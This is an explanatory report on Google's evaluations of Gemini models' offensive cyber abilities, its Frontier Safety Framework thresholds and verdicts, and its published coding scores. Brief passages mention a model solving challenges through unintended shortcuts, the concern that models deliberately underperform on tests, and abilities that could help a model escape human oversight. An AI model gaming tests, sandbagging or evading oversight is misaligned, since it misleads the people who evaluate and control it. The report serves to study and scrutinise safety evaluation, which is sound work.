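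Google's experts read the transcripts of both attempts and concluded that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and that the model could probably have solved them in the intended way. Google therefore counted both attempts, describing this as erring on the side of caution.

Counting such doubtful successes is reasonable in a test for dangerous abilities, where underestimating the model is the more serious mistake. Real attackers also take whatever route works, so finding an overlooked file is a useful skill for them even if the challenge was meant to test a different one. In a coding benchmark, leaving these successes out would be more cautious, because counting them makes the model look better than it is.

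Without the two shortcuts, the score would be 9 of 12, still well above the Gemini 2.5 models' score of 6. So the conclusion that the model had improved does not depend on the experts' judgement. A more direct check would be to close the shortcuts and rerun the two challenges.

### Version 2: attacks with several stages

Google expected version 1 to become too easy and had been working with the same outside company on a harder set. Version 2 consists of simulated attacks with several stages. A model might have to gather information about a network, exploit a flaw to get into one machine, map the other machines it can now reach, and then exploit a second flaw. Unlike version 1, version 2 also covers all seven kinds of attack in the paper by Rodriguez and colleagues.

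Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in version 1 but completed none of the 13 in version 2. Google called these results preliminary.

Chaining the stages adds difficulties that separate tests don't have. Nobody tells the model where one stage ends and the next begins. It has to recognise which of its findings, such as a password or the name of another machine, will be useful later. It also has to keep track of a much longer history, and earlier models had trouble keeping track even on short tasks.

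Arithmetic is also part of the explanation. Suppose a challenge has four stages, a model has the same chance of getting through each one, and it gets 50 attempts. The table compares the model's chance of succeeding at least once with its chance on a challenge with only one such stage.

| Chance of passing one stage | One-stage challenge, 50 attempts | Four-stage challenge, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
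| 10% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 30% | Almost 100% | 33% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 96% |

A model that passes a stage only one time in ten would solve nearly all of the one-stage challenges and almost none of the four-stage ones. The calculation is too simple for real attacks, because stages differ in difficulty and a model that lacks some piece of knowledge will fail every time. But it shows how the same model can score 11 out of 12 on one set of challenges and 0 out of 13 on another, and how a moderate improvement in reliability can take a model from solving almost none of the long challenges to solving almost all of them.

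So, as with Hack The Box, a score of zero gives little warning here. A count of completed stages would have shown how close Gemini 3 Pro was.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think

Google said that Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyber capabilities had increased but did not say how many challenges it solved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run its tests for severe risks but published only a quick summary.

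That criticism is fair for the cyber results in particular. In the same table, Google gave exact scores for a test of machine learning research, on which 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 and 3 Pro averaged 1.04. Exact scores for both models on version 2 would have been useful, because "an increase" could mean one simulated attack solved or six.

Google tested the model with and without Deep Think, its parallel-reasoning mode, and found that Deep Think did considerably worse after accounting for the cost of running the model.

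This adjustment makes sense because the benchmark is meant to indicate how much cheaper a model makes an attack. In a hypothetical case, an ordinary attempt costs $10 and works 10% of the time, while a Deep Think attempt costs $100 and works 30% of the time. Deep Think is three times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but $100 buys ten ordinary attempts, which have a 65% chance of at least one success. The same reasoning applies whenever an expensive mode is only somewhat more reliable than a cheap one.

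Cost matters less to some attackers, such as a well-funded state agency trying to get into one specific target. The more relevant result for them is that Deep Think showed no sign of higher capability even when Google let it use a lot of computation. One possible reason is that much of the information an attacker needs, such as which services a machine is running, can only come from the target. A model might learn this by running another command, but not by reasoning longer before each one.

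### Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon

In October 2026, Dragan and Popa reported that Gemini 4 Argon solved all 12 of Google's cyber scenarios, while the previous generation solved five. The size of the improvement depends on which model scored five and whether the 12 scenarios come from the 13 challenges in version 2.

The 12 scenarios can't be the 12 hard challenges of version 1. Gemini 3 Pro had already solved 11 of those and the Gemini 2.5 models six, so no published score for an earlier generation matches the five. Version 2 fits much better, because a simulated attack could naturally be called a "scenario" and 12 is only one short of that version's total. Google may have dropped a faulty or impractical challenge, as it did with five InterCode-CTF tasks. Or it may have built a new set, in which case Gemini 3 Pro's zero and Argon's 12 come from different tests.

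If the scenarios do come from version 2, the five can't be Gemini 3 Pro's original result, which was zero. It could come from a retest of that model with a better harness, but a later model is more likely. Google DeepMind's list of model cards has several Flash models between 3.1 Pro and Argon but no other Pro model. Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore the most natural candidate, as the last large general-purpose model of the third generation, but Gemini 3.8 Flash was released more recently, and we can't tell from the figures alone which model was tested.

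On the most likely reading, Google's models went from completing none of these simulated attacks to completing all of them in eleven months. That is a very large change in what they can do without help, but their underlying skill may have grown more gradually. In the four-stage example above, models with a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of passing each stage would solve about none, four, and eleven or twelve of 12 challenges, respectively, which is close to the sequence Google reported.

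AI developers have become concerned that a model might recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Argon's perfect score means that it can't have done so on these scenarios, but the concern still applies to low scores, including any that a future model gets on a harder set. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but no separate section on it in its cybersecurity chapter.

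But the 12 scenarios can no longer show improvement, because Argon scored 12 out of 12. About two weeks after publishing Argon's results, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and the ability to work on long tasks. Multi-stage attacks require that ability, so Carbon should do at least as well as Argon, but it could not score higher. Google has published no key skills score for Carbon, only results on other benchmarks.

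### Tests by outside groups

Google also pays or invites independent groups to test some of its models with their own methods. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, these groups built virtual networks like a company's, with realistic flaws, simulated users, incomplete information and defences for the model to overcome. They looked at whether the model could improve an attacker's existing methods and speed up repetitive work. They found it capable at cybersecurity tasks and markedly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

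The groups that tested an earlier, similar version of Gemini 3 Pro found it faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering and using tools for a well-defined purpose. It did better on easy tasks and still had difficulty completing hard ones. Google says its own cybersecurity team found these results consistent with the internal ones.

The outside groups' findings seem inconsistent with the model solving 11 of Google's 12 hard challenges, possibly because those groups used realistic scenarios, which would make their hard tasks more like version 2. It is difficult to say how strongly their findings support Google's without the number of tasks or success rates.

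The speed comparison is the most useful part, because the key skills benchmark doesn't provide one. On that benchmark, Google counts solved challenges and then has to judge what they imply for an attacker's costs. If a model does in ten minutes what takes a professional a day, the saving can be measured fairly directly.

### What the challenges leave out

Some of the version 1 challenges include detection software, but an attacker can also face human defenders. If they notice something, they can disconnect a machine, change the passwords or watch the intruder to learn more.

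This omission matters more because the benchmark counts one success as enough. A model can fail 49 times, set off every alarm and still get credit for its fiftieth attempt, because each attempt starts afresh. At a real company, defenders alerted by the first clumsy attempt might fix the flaw before the model found it. An attacker with many similar targets can fail against most of them and still succeed, so the rule is more realistic for indiscriminate crime than for an attack on one well-guarded organisation.

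Real networks are also larger. Rodriguez and colleagues noted that a company may have many connected machines, each set up differently, and that an attacker has to decide which ones are worth the effort. Most capture-the-flag challenges offer one machine or a few. Version 2 narrows this gap by making the model map a network, but a test environment contains only what its builders put there, and it usually has much less irrelevant material to search through.

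Deception is also difficult to test in this format, in which a program checks whether a model found a string of characters. Phishing, one of the seven kinds of attack, works only if a person believes a message, and a program can't check whether an employee would have clicked on a link.

The benchmark also leaves out the human attacker. It tests what a model does alone, as a proxy for how much the model would help someone. An expert could help a model that is stuck, so the two together might succeed where the model alone fails. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that novices and technically skilled users found the harder capture-the-flag challenges very difficult, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND now considers all of those challenges solvable by people with no cyber expertise, because AI agents can run the commands themselves.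 Testing the model alone is therefore becoming a better guide to what a beginner could do with it.

RAND also pointed out that tests like these cover only attack, while AI may be helping defenders too. A company can use the same ability to find a flaw and fix it before an attacker exploits it. A rise from five scenarios to 12 shows that the model has become more useful against an unchanging target, but real targets may be getting harder to attack.

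## Critical capability levels and Google's verdict on each model

Google judges whether a model is dangerous by whether it has reached a critical capability level, the central idea of the Frontier Safety Framework. Google's staff decide this from the number of challenges the model solved, combined with other evidence. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but Google placed it below the level for cyberattacks. Eleven months later, after Gemini 4 Argon solved all 12 of its scenarios, Google could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

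### A level, a threshold and a score

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as one at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". To set a level, Google works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so.

The only critical capability level for cyberattacks is now Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Harm is additional if it would not happen without generative AI. Expected harm is the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, so a small rise in the chance of a disastrous attack can count as much as a large rise in the chance of a lesser one. The framework doesn't give a numerical threshold for "severe".

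Google sets an alert threshold slightly below a critical capability level. When a model crosses the threshold, Google considers it possible that a model will reach the level before the next full assessment. The right place for the threshold therefore depends partly on how fast models are improving and how often Google tests them. If progress were very slow, the threshold could be almost at the critical level.

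A test score is a bit like the reading on a river gauge. The alert threshold is then the mark at which a town issues flood warnings, and the critical capability level is the height at which water enters the houses. Unlike that height, the harm a model would add can't be measured in advance, so Google has to infer it from tests, estimates of attackers' costs and expert opinion.

Google doesn't say in its Gemini 3 Pro report how many challenges a model must solve to reach the cyber alert threshold. It says Gemini 3 Pro passed the threshold by solving 11 of 12, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had already met an alert threshold by solving six. Either six was enough, or Google used a different threshold for Gemini 3 Pro. Version 3.1 of the framework also lets Google base alert thresholds on expert assessments and other information, so an outsider can't reliably predict a verdict from a score.

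### How the cyber levels changed

| Version | Date | Treatment of cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Cybersecurity is one of four risk areas, alongside a separate one for autonomy |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Cyber Autonomy Level 1 and Cyber Uplift Level 1, both defined by savings for attackers |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Cyber Uplift Level 1 only, defined by expected harm |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Same definition, with stricter security recommended for the model |

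Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* gave completing long, complex tasks and writing sophisticated malware as two examples of abilities that could count as critical. Google said at the time that the risks were beyond the capabilities of existing models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores support this, since it had solved none of the hard hacking challenges.

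Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) removed the general autonomy area. Google explained that a new section, on AI systems that deliberately undermine human control, covered most of the advanced risk. But version 2.0 had an autonomy level specifically for cyberattacks, Cyber Autonomy Level 1, which a model would reach if it could drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly protected organisations, for example by fully automating them.

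A model would reach Cyber Uplift Level 1 if its help cut the resources needed for high-impact attacks to a tenth or less of the amount needed with the AI tools of 2024. Such attacks included stealing sensitive data from well-protected organisations and causing large-scale, predictable effects on critical national infrastructure.

Based on the cost survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, AI would have to do everything except exploitation for free, or achieve something equivalent, to cut the cost of an average attack tenfold. If AI did all the reconnaissance and weaponisation for free, the attack would still cost about 45% as much. The survey measured costs without AI tools, which is not quite the baseline in version 2.0, but a model that excelled at only one or two phases would clearly have fallen short of a tenfold saving.

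Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, replaced the tenfold saving with the current definition based on expected harm. It also changed the baseline from the AI tools of 2024 to no generative AI, which makes the level easier to reach because help that attackers could already get from a 2024 chatbot now counts. Switching from savings to harm could make the level easier or harder to reach.

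Suppose an attack costs $1 million to carry out and does $500 million of damage, and a model halves the cost, which is far less than a tenfold saving. If more criminal groups can now afford the attack, and the expected number of attacks rises from one a year to three, the model adds $1 billion of expected harm a year. But a tenfold saving might add very little harm if only a few well-funded state agencies are interested in the attack.

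The change makes sense because the framework is meant to prevent harm, and Version 2.0 acknowledged that it was unclear how far its levels would translate into real-world harm. But outsiders could try to check a tenfold saving. Expected harm is harder to check because it depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well their targets would defend themselves, and a benchmark can't measure either. Google's tests still aim to estimate savings for attackers, so someone has to convert those savings into expected harm, and Google has not published a formula for this.

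Version 3.0 also dropped Cyber Autonomy Level 1 without giving a reason. Automated attacks on weak targets can still fall under the remaining level, but only if they count as high-impact and add enough expected harm. It is unclear how Google would classify a model that let one person carry out minor attacks on thousands of small businesses, which together might do enormous damage. That model would have fitted version 2.0's autonomy level well.

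### Tracked capability levels

Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm. Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and another for stealth and situational awareness, abilities that could help a model escape human oversight.

Google has no tracked level for cyberattacks, although it said it may add tracked levels in other areas. The contents list of its safety report on Argon shows assessments of both tracked and critical levels in the chapters on weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but only of the critical level in the cybersecurity chapter.

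Google uses the alert threshold to detect when severe harm may be close, not when a model has already become useful for significant but smaller attacks. Google can still apply safeguards against such attacks, and says it takes precautions before models reach any level. But no defined cyber level requires it to formally assess and accept the risk of these smaller attacks before release.

### From a score to a verdict

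In the current version of the framework, the route from a test to a verdict is roughly as follows:

1. Google decides whether the model needs a full assessment. A new frontier model normally gets one before its first release outside the company. A later version gets one only if it has improved enough to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting its risks.
2. Testers run "early warning evaluations", which for cyber include the key skills benchmark. They try to give the model suitable tools and enough computing power, so that the result reflects what attackers could build with it.
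3. If the model meets an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical capability level, consulting inside and outside experts as needed, and draws up a response plan.
4. Cybersecurity experts review the results and judge whether the model has reached the level.
5. Google allows for a safety margin, because both the tests and its ideas about how attacks would happen may be wrong.

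The safety margin allows a third verdict besides deciding that a model has or hasn't reached a critical capability level (CCL). Google can classify the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and apply safeguards accordingly. This classification doesn't mean that Google thinks the model has probably reached the level.

Google initially could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but after further analysis it concluded that the model had not.

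Expert judgement matters at almost every step, and Google acknowledges in the framework that assessments will often be partly subjective. Other companies face the same problem. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that all the Forum's members have published frameworks that cover advanced cyber threats. It describes both setting and evaluating the thresholds as challenging.

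### The verdicts

Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 came out before the framework existed. The table lists the verdicts on Cyber Uplift Level 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the large models that followed it.

| Model | Date | Framework version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 2.0 | Alert threshold met, level not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 2.0 | Alert threshold met, level not reached |
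| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3.0 | Alert threshold met, level not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.0 | Alert threshold met, level not reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 3.1 | Google could not rule out that the model had reached the level |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 3.1 | No public verdict found |

The first four models received the same verdict, "alert threshold met", although they differ greatly. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved half of the hard challenges in version 1 of the key skills benchmark, and 3 Pro solved nearly all of them. The verdict covers any result between the alert threshold and the critical capability level, so the verdicts alone do not show any change between June 2025 and February 2026.

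According to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, both 3.1 Pro and 3 Pro met the alert threshold, but neither provided the uplift that the critical level requires. ConductAtlas, which publishes and analyzes excerpts from AI companies' documents, adds that such a disclosure may be relevant to the European Union's AI Act, which has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

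Google does not appear to have published a cyber verdict for Gemini 4 Carbon, possibly because it treats Carbon as a version of Argon. The framework counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Google would then need a new assessment only if Carbon's improvements undermined the reasons for accepting Argon's risks. The framework also allows Google to skip the assessment for a small, low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. This could explain the lack of a verdict when Kavukcuoglu announced Carbon in October, but not after the general release in November.

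It would be surprising if Google had ruled out the level for Carbon, since it could not rule it out for Argon and describes Carbon as its strongest model. To reach a milder verdict on Carbon, Google would need new evidence that success in the simulated attacks helps attackers less than it had feared.

### Why Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the level

Gemini 3 Pro is the hardest of these cases to judge because it solved nearly all the hard challenges in version 1 but completed none of the simulated attacks in version 2. Google gave more weight to version 2.

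Its reason was that version 1 doesn't test whether a model can put the stages of an attack together. Failing version 1 would be good evidence that a model is not very dangerous, but passing it is much weaker evidence that a model is very dangerous. By November 2025, version 1 could no longer show how far 3 Pro was from the critical capability level, but version 2 at least showed that the model could not complete realistic attacks on its own.

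But Cyber Uplift Level 1 concerns how much a model helps people, and a model can help without completing an attack alone. An attacker could take over at the one stage where the model gets stuck and still save most of the work on the other stages. Google had already made this point about Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025.

The score of zero on version 2 would have been more relevant to Cyber Autonomy Level 1, which covered complete attacks, but Google had removed that level two months before it published the verdict. Its main published evidence about assistance was therefore a test of automation.

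Google also had other evidence. Outside testers found that 3 Pro still struggled with hard tasks, and Google's experts considered what the results implied for attackers' costs. An estimate of how much the model lowers those costs would have supported the verdict better than the score of zero did. The report describes producing such an estimate as the overall aim of the tests, but doesn't give one. The verdict was reasonable, since a model that can't finish any of 13 simulated attacks probably leaves a lot of work to its user. But Google wrote that preliminary results "confirm" that the model was below the level, which is too strong for a test that measured something slightly different.

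### Does the bar move as models reach it?

A critic could argue that Google's verdicts will always be reassuring if it can switch to a harder test whenever a model does well. Google retired its three early sets of challenges, then relied on version 2 of the key skills benchmark once a model had nearly solved the hard part of version 1. It had not announced beforehand what score on version 2 would count as reaching the level.

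The critic could also point to two changes in the framework. Google changed the definition of Cyber Uplift Level 1 less than two months before the verdict on 3 Pro. Since April 2026, the framework has also explicitly allowed the response plan for a model that reaches the alert threshold to include updating that threshold, if the model's risks are acceptable and its abilities are still far from the critical level.

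Google's verdict on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats became milder when its framework changed. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think met the alert threshold in this area under version 2.0 of the framework. Gemini 3 Pro did not meet it under version 3.0, which Google called better calibrated to real-world harm. The newer model did better on some biology questions, but it did not improve significantly on a test of virology laboratory skills and often left out details that an attacker would need, so the milder verdict may well have been correct. We can't tell how much of the change came from the evidence and how much from the new rules.

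In Google's defence, replacing a test is different from moving the level. A school that sets a harder exam because everyone got full marks on the last one has not changed what it means to be good at mathematics. Google had also planned the harder test in advance, not in response to 3 Pro's score. The alert threshold had some effect, since Google reported that 2.5 Pro met it in June 2025 and continued to apply safeguards to later models.

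The verdict on Argon is the best test of the objection so far. After Argon's perfect score on the 12 scenarios, Google accepted that it could no longer rule out the level. It could plausibly have called the scenarios too easy and waited for results on an even harder set, because simulated attacks leave out human defenders and much of the complexity of real networks. A good enough score can evidently change the verdict, so the strongest version of the objection, that Google always moves the bar, is wrong.

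A weaker form of the objection still holds, because Google has not said how many scenarios a model could solve before it would stop ruling out the level. The previous generation solved five, and if that model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, five was compatible with a verdict of "not reached". The verdict could have changed at six or at 12. Google could answer this objection by publishing the result that would lead to each verdict before it tests its next model. Expert judgement would still be necessary, but Google would have to explain any departure from the published mark.

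"Cannot rule out" is also a less definite conclusion than "reached". Google could later decide that Argon was below the level after all, as it did with Deep Think's weapons-related verdict. New experiments showing that people gain little from Argon's help would be a good reason to do so, but another change in the definition would strengthen the critic's case.

### What the verdicts led to

Meeting an alert threshold requires Google to make a response plan, but not to delay a release. Version 2.0, which applied to the Gemini 2.5 models, said that a plan might put deployment or further development on hold if suitable safeguards were not available. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 leave out that sentence but still require an internal review before Google releases a model that has reached a critical level.

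Google continued to apply safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro as a precaution, and judged that they substantially reduced the risk. The framework's examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, checking users' identities and fixing jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions.

When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google has to produce a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body has to approve the release. Google should also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because someone who steals them may be able to remove the safeguards. For Cyber Uplift Level 1, Version 3.1 recommends "Security Level 2+", which builds on a RAND scale and adds protection against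 insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

Google acknowledges that states might want to steal such a model, but considers stronger security unlikely to be worth the harm to innovation, partly because automated defences may improve too. Under its release rules, Google can also consider what other public models can do, since releasing a model adds less risk if attackers can already use an equally capable one with weaker safeguards.

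Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Google released Argon in stages, giving vetted cyber defenders the model first and without guardrails. The model might have reached a critical level, but the framework treats the scale of a release as part of the risk, and a small group of vetted defenders is less likely to misuse a model than the general public. The defenders could also use their early access to find and repair flaws before attackers had the same model.

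The head start lasted only about two weeks. Once paying customers had Argon too, Google had to rely much more on the model's safeguards.

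## The coding scores Google published for the same models

Google has published coding scores for every generation of Gemini, but no single benchmark covers them all. The tasks have also become much longer. In 2023 a model wrote one short function at a time, while one Gemini 4 benchmark allows up to 20 hours for a single project.

### What the benchmarks ask for

HumanEval and Natural2Code test whether a model can write short functions. In one HumanEval problem, for example, the model must write a function that takes a list of numbers and checks whether any two of them are closer together than a given distance. The description contains everything the model needs, and a correct answer is only a few lines long.

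LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests, where the main difficulty is finding an efficient method. For example, contestants might get the positions of 200,000 houses along a road and have to place ten fire stations so that the longest distance from any house to its nearest station is as short as possible. A program that tried every combination would be correct but would not finish in time. LiveCodeBench Pro takes its problems from the contest website Codeforces and from two international competitions, one for university students and one for school pupils.

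Aider Polyglot tests whether a model can edit existing code in several programming languages. For example, a model might have to complete a bank account program so that it refuses withdrawals once the account is closed. The model can send back the whole file or only the changes. In the preview model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported that the May 2025 version scored 76.5% with whole files and 72.7% with changes only.

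SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in real open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model gets a project's code from before a repair and the original description of the problem. For example, users of a calendar program might have complained that events move to the wrong day when the clocks change. The model has to find the responsible lines and write a correction. The testers then check that the problem is gone and that everything that worked before still works. *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a newer benchmark of the same type, with 1,865 problems from 41 projects. Google uses its public part.

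SWE-sweep gives the model only the code, with no description of the problem, and the model has to find the bugs itself. Researchers from Meta, Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere built it from 100 open-source projects containing 4,100 known bugs, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布*. They kept only bugs that a careful reader could spot from the project alone, such as a function that should sort dates, according to its comment, but returns them in the wrong order. Fixing a bug that isn't among the known ones earns no points, and a model that breaks something in a project scores zero for that run.

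Terminal-Bench tests how well models complete tasks through a command line. Each task consists of an instruction, a container and a script that checks the result. In an example from Epoch AI, the model gets a file of laser measurements of graphene, a form of carbon. It has to fit curves to two peaks in the data and save the results in a particular format, and it must choose which programs to use and in what order. Vals AI, a company that runs AI benchmarks, gave a model credit for a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task only if it passed every check on a single attempt.

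FrontierSWE 2 has the longest tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists 34 of them, including rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language and training a model to forecast the weather. The model has up to 20 hours for each task. It can earn partial credit, and the main score is the average over five runs, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the model finished 60% of the tasks.

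### The scores

Most of the figures below come from four sets of results. Google's June 2025 technical report compares Gemini 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces part of Google's launch table for Gemini 3 Pro, including new results for 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* compares 3.1 Pro with 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's current Gemini page covers the fourth generation, alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

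| Benchmark | 1.0 Ultra | 1.5 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Pro | 3 Pro | 3.1 Pro | 4 Argon | 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 74.4% | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| LiveCodeBench | – | 29.7% | 29.1% | 74.2% | – | – | – | – |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | – | – | – | 1,775 | 2,439 | 2,887 | – | – |
| Aider Polyglot | – | 16.9% | 21.3% | 82.2% | – | – | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 22.3% | 21.4% | 59.6% | 76.2% | 80.6% | – | – |
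| SWE-Bench Pro (public part) | – | – | – | – | 43.3% | 54.2% | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | – | – | – | 32.6% | 56.9% | 68.5% | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 57.1% | 65.2% |
| FrontierSWE 2 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 55.0% | 61.2% |
| SWE-sweep | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 9.6% |

A dash means that the sources in the next table give no figure.

| Benchmark | What the score counts | Source |
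|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Share of 164 problems solved | Google's report on Gemini 1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Single attempt, problems from January to May 2025 | Google, June 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Elo rating, as in chess | timkellogg.me for 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind for the others |
| Aider Polyglot | Average of three runs | Google, June 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Single attempt | Google up to 2.5 Pro, then Google DeepMind |
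| SWE-Bench Pro | Single attempt | Google DeepMind |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Share of tasks completed in the Terminus-2 harness | timkellogg.me for 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind for the others |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Share of tasks completed | Google DeepMind, 2026 |
| FrontierSWE 2 | Average of five runs, with partial credit | Google DeepMind, 2026 |
| SWE-sweep | Share of known bugs repaired | Google DeepMind, 2026 |

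The coding scores hardly changed between Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, then rose sharply with 2.5 Pro, partly because 2.0 Flash is a smaller kind of model than the other two. Google left its experimental 2.0 Pro out of the comparison, though it described that model as its best for coding at the time.

Google also changed how it trained Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. It used more code, including code from whole projects, and then trained the models on a varied set of engineering tasks. Google found that 2.5 models did better on LiveCodeBench when they could reason for longer before answering. The effect of each change is unclear because Google did not publish results with only one of them in place.

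LiveCodeBench Pro gives a rating with no fixed maximum. 3.1 Pro is rated 448 points above 3 Pro. Under the usual chess formula, a player with that lead would expect to take about 93% of the points in games against the lower-rated player. That is a large improvement for three months, but contest problems have little in common with most professional programming, and scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only 4.4 percentage points over the same period.

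### Where the series break

SWE-bench Verified covers the longest run of releases, five from Gemini 1.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro. The score rose from 22.3% to 80.6%. The 1.5 Pro in the comparison is a later version than the original from February 2024.

Epoch AI, which is independent of Google, also scores 3.1 Pro higher than 3 Pro, at 76% versus 73%. Both scores are a few points below Google's, possibly because of a different harness.

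The series ends with 3.1 Pro because Google's current table for Gemini 4 has no SWE-bench Verified row. Google may have dropped the benchmark for the reasons in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which came out four days after 3.1 Pro. OpenAI, which had published the benchmark in 2024, found that some of its tests were faulty and that the answers had leaked into training data, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Google had already reported a SWE-Bench Pro score for 3.1 Pro, but its Gemini 4 table doesn't include that benchmark either.

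None of the benchmarks in the table covers both 3.1 Pro and 4 Argon, so we can't compare their coding scores to the large improvement in Google's cyber results between those generations. Terminal-Bench comes closest, but the two models took different versions of it. 3.1 Pro scored 68.5% on version 2.0 and Argon scored 57.1% on version 4.0, so the lower score doesn't mean that Argon is worse at command-line work.

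Google has changed versions of Terminal-Bench several times in one year. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash links to results on version 2.1. The scores for Argon and Carbon are on 4.0, while those for Hydrogen and Neon, which came a few weeks after Carbon, are on 4.1 and adjusted for cheating. Neon's score on 4.1 is 65.2%, the same as Carbon's on 4.0, but this does not mean the models are equal.

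Google also dropped earlier benchmarks. Its June 2025 comparison leaves out HumanEval and Natural2Code, and later tables leave out Aider Polyglot and replace LiveCodeBench with LiveCodeBench Pro. Models could still improve on Aider Polyglot when Google stopped using it, since 2.5 Pro failed almost a fifth of the tasks. But the benchmark tests small edits, and by then Google was promoting its models for much larger jobs.

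### Figures that Google later replaced

A Gemini model can have several scores on the same benchmark. For 2.5 Pro, Google reported LiveCodeBench scores of 70.4% for the March 2025 version, 75.6% for the May version and 74.2% in June. The lower June score doesn't show a decline, because it covers problems from January to May 2025, while the earlier two cover October 2024 to February 2025. The June report also gives two scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 29.7% in a table and 30.5% in the text.

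Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the launch table, as timkellogg.me recorded it, and 56.9% in the table for 3.1 Pro. Both results used the Terminus-2 harness. The original Terminal-Bench had 80 tasks, and on a set of that size the difference would be about two tasks, which could easily come from rerunning the test. The choice of score slightly affects the comparison with 3.1 Pro, which leads by 14.3 points using the launch figure and 11.6 using the newer one.

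For Gemini 4, some of the figures in Google's table are marked "AA", which presumably stands for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a score of 64% for Carbon on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 65.2% in Google's table. Artificial Analysis ran Carbon in Google's Antigravity software to get the 64%, as part of a comparison of coding agents, and the 65.2% may come from a different harness. Carbon came second in that comparison, which Artificial Analysis considered a notable improvement because Google's models had previously done poorly as coding agents.

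The choice of harness can make a much larger difference. On SWE-sweep, Gemini 4 Neon repaired 39.0% of the bugs in Google's own harness but only 12.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a simple public one. The gap is surprising because 杨 reported that the benchmark's creators had found no clear advantage in using other harnesses. Google's harness may be unusually well suited to searching a whole project, or it may let the model work for longer.

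Google's table doesn't name the harness used for Carbon's 9.6%. But it lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 9.5%, the same as that model's score on the public SWE-sweep leaderboard, where every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. Carbon's score is therefore probably comparable with Neon's 12.8%, not with Neon's 39.0%.

### One attempt or several

For SWE-bench Verified, Google published both single-attempt and multiple-attempt figures for the same six models in June 2025:

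| Model | Single attempt | Multiple attempts | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.6% | 19.7% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.3% | 34.2% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 12.5% | 23.1% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.4% | 34.2% | 12.8 |
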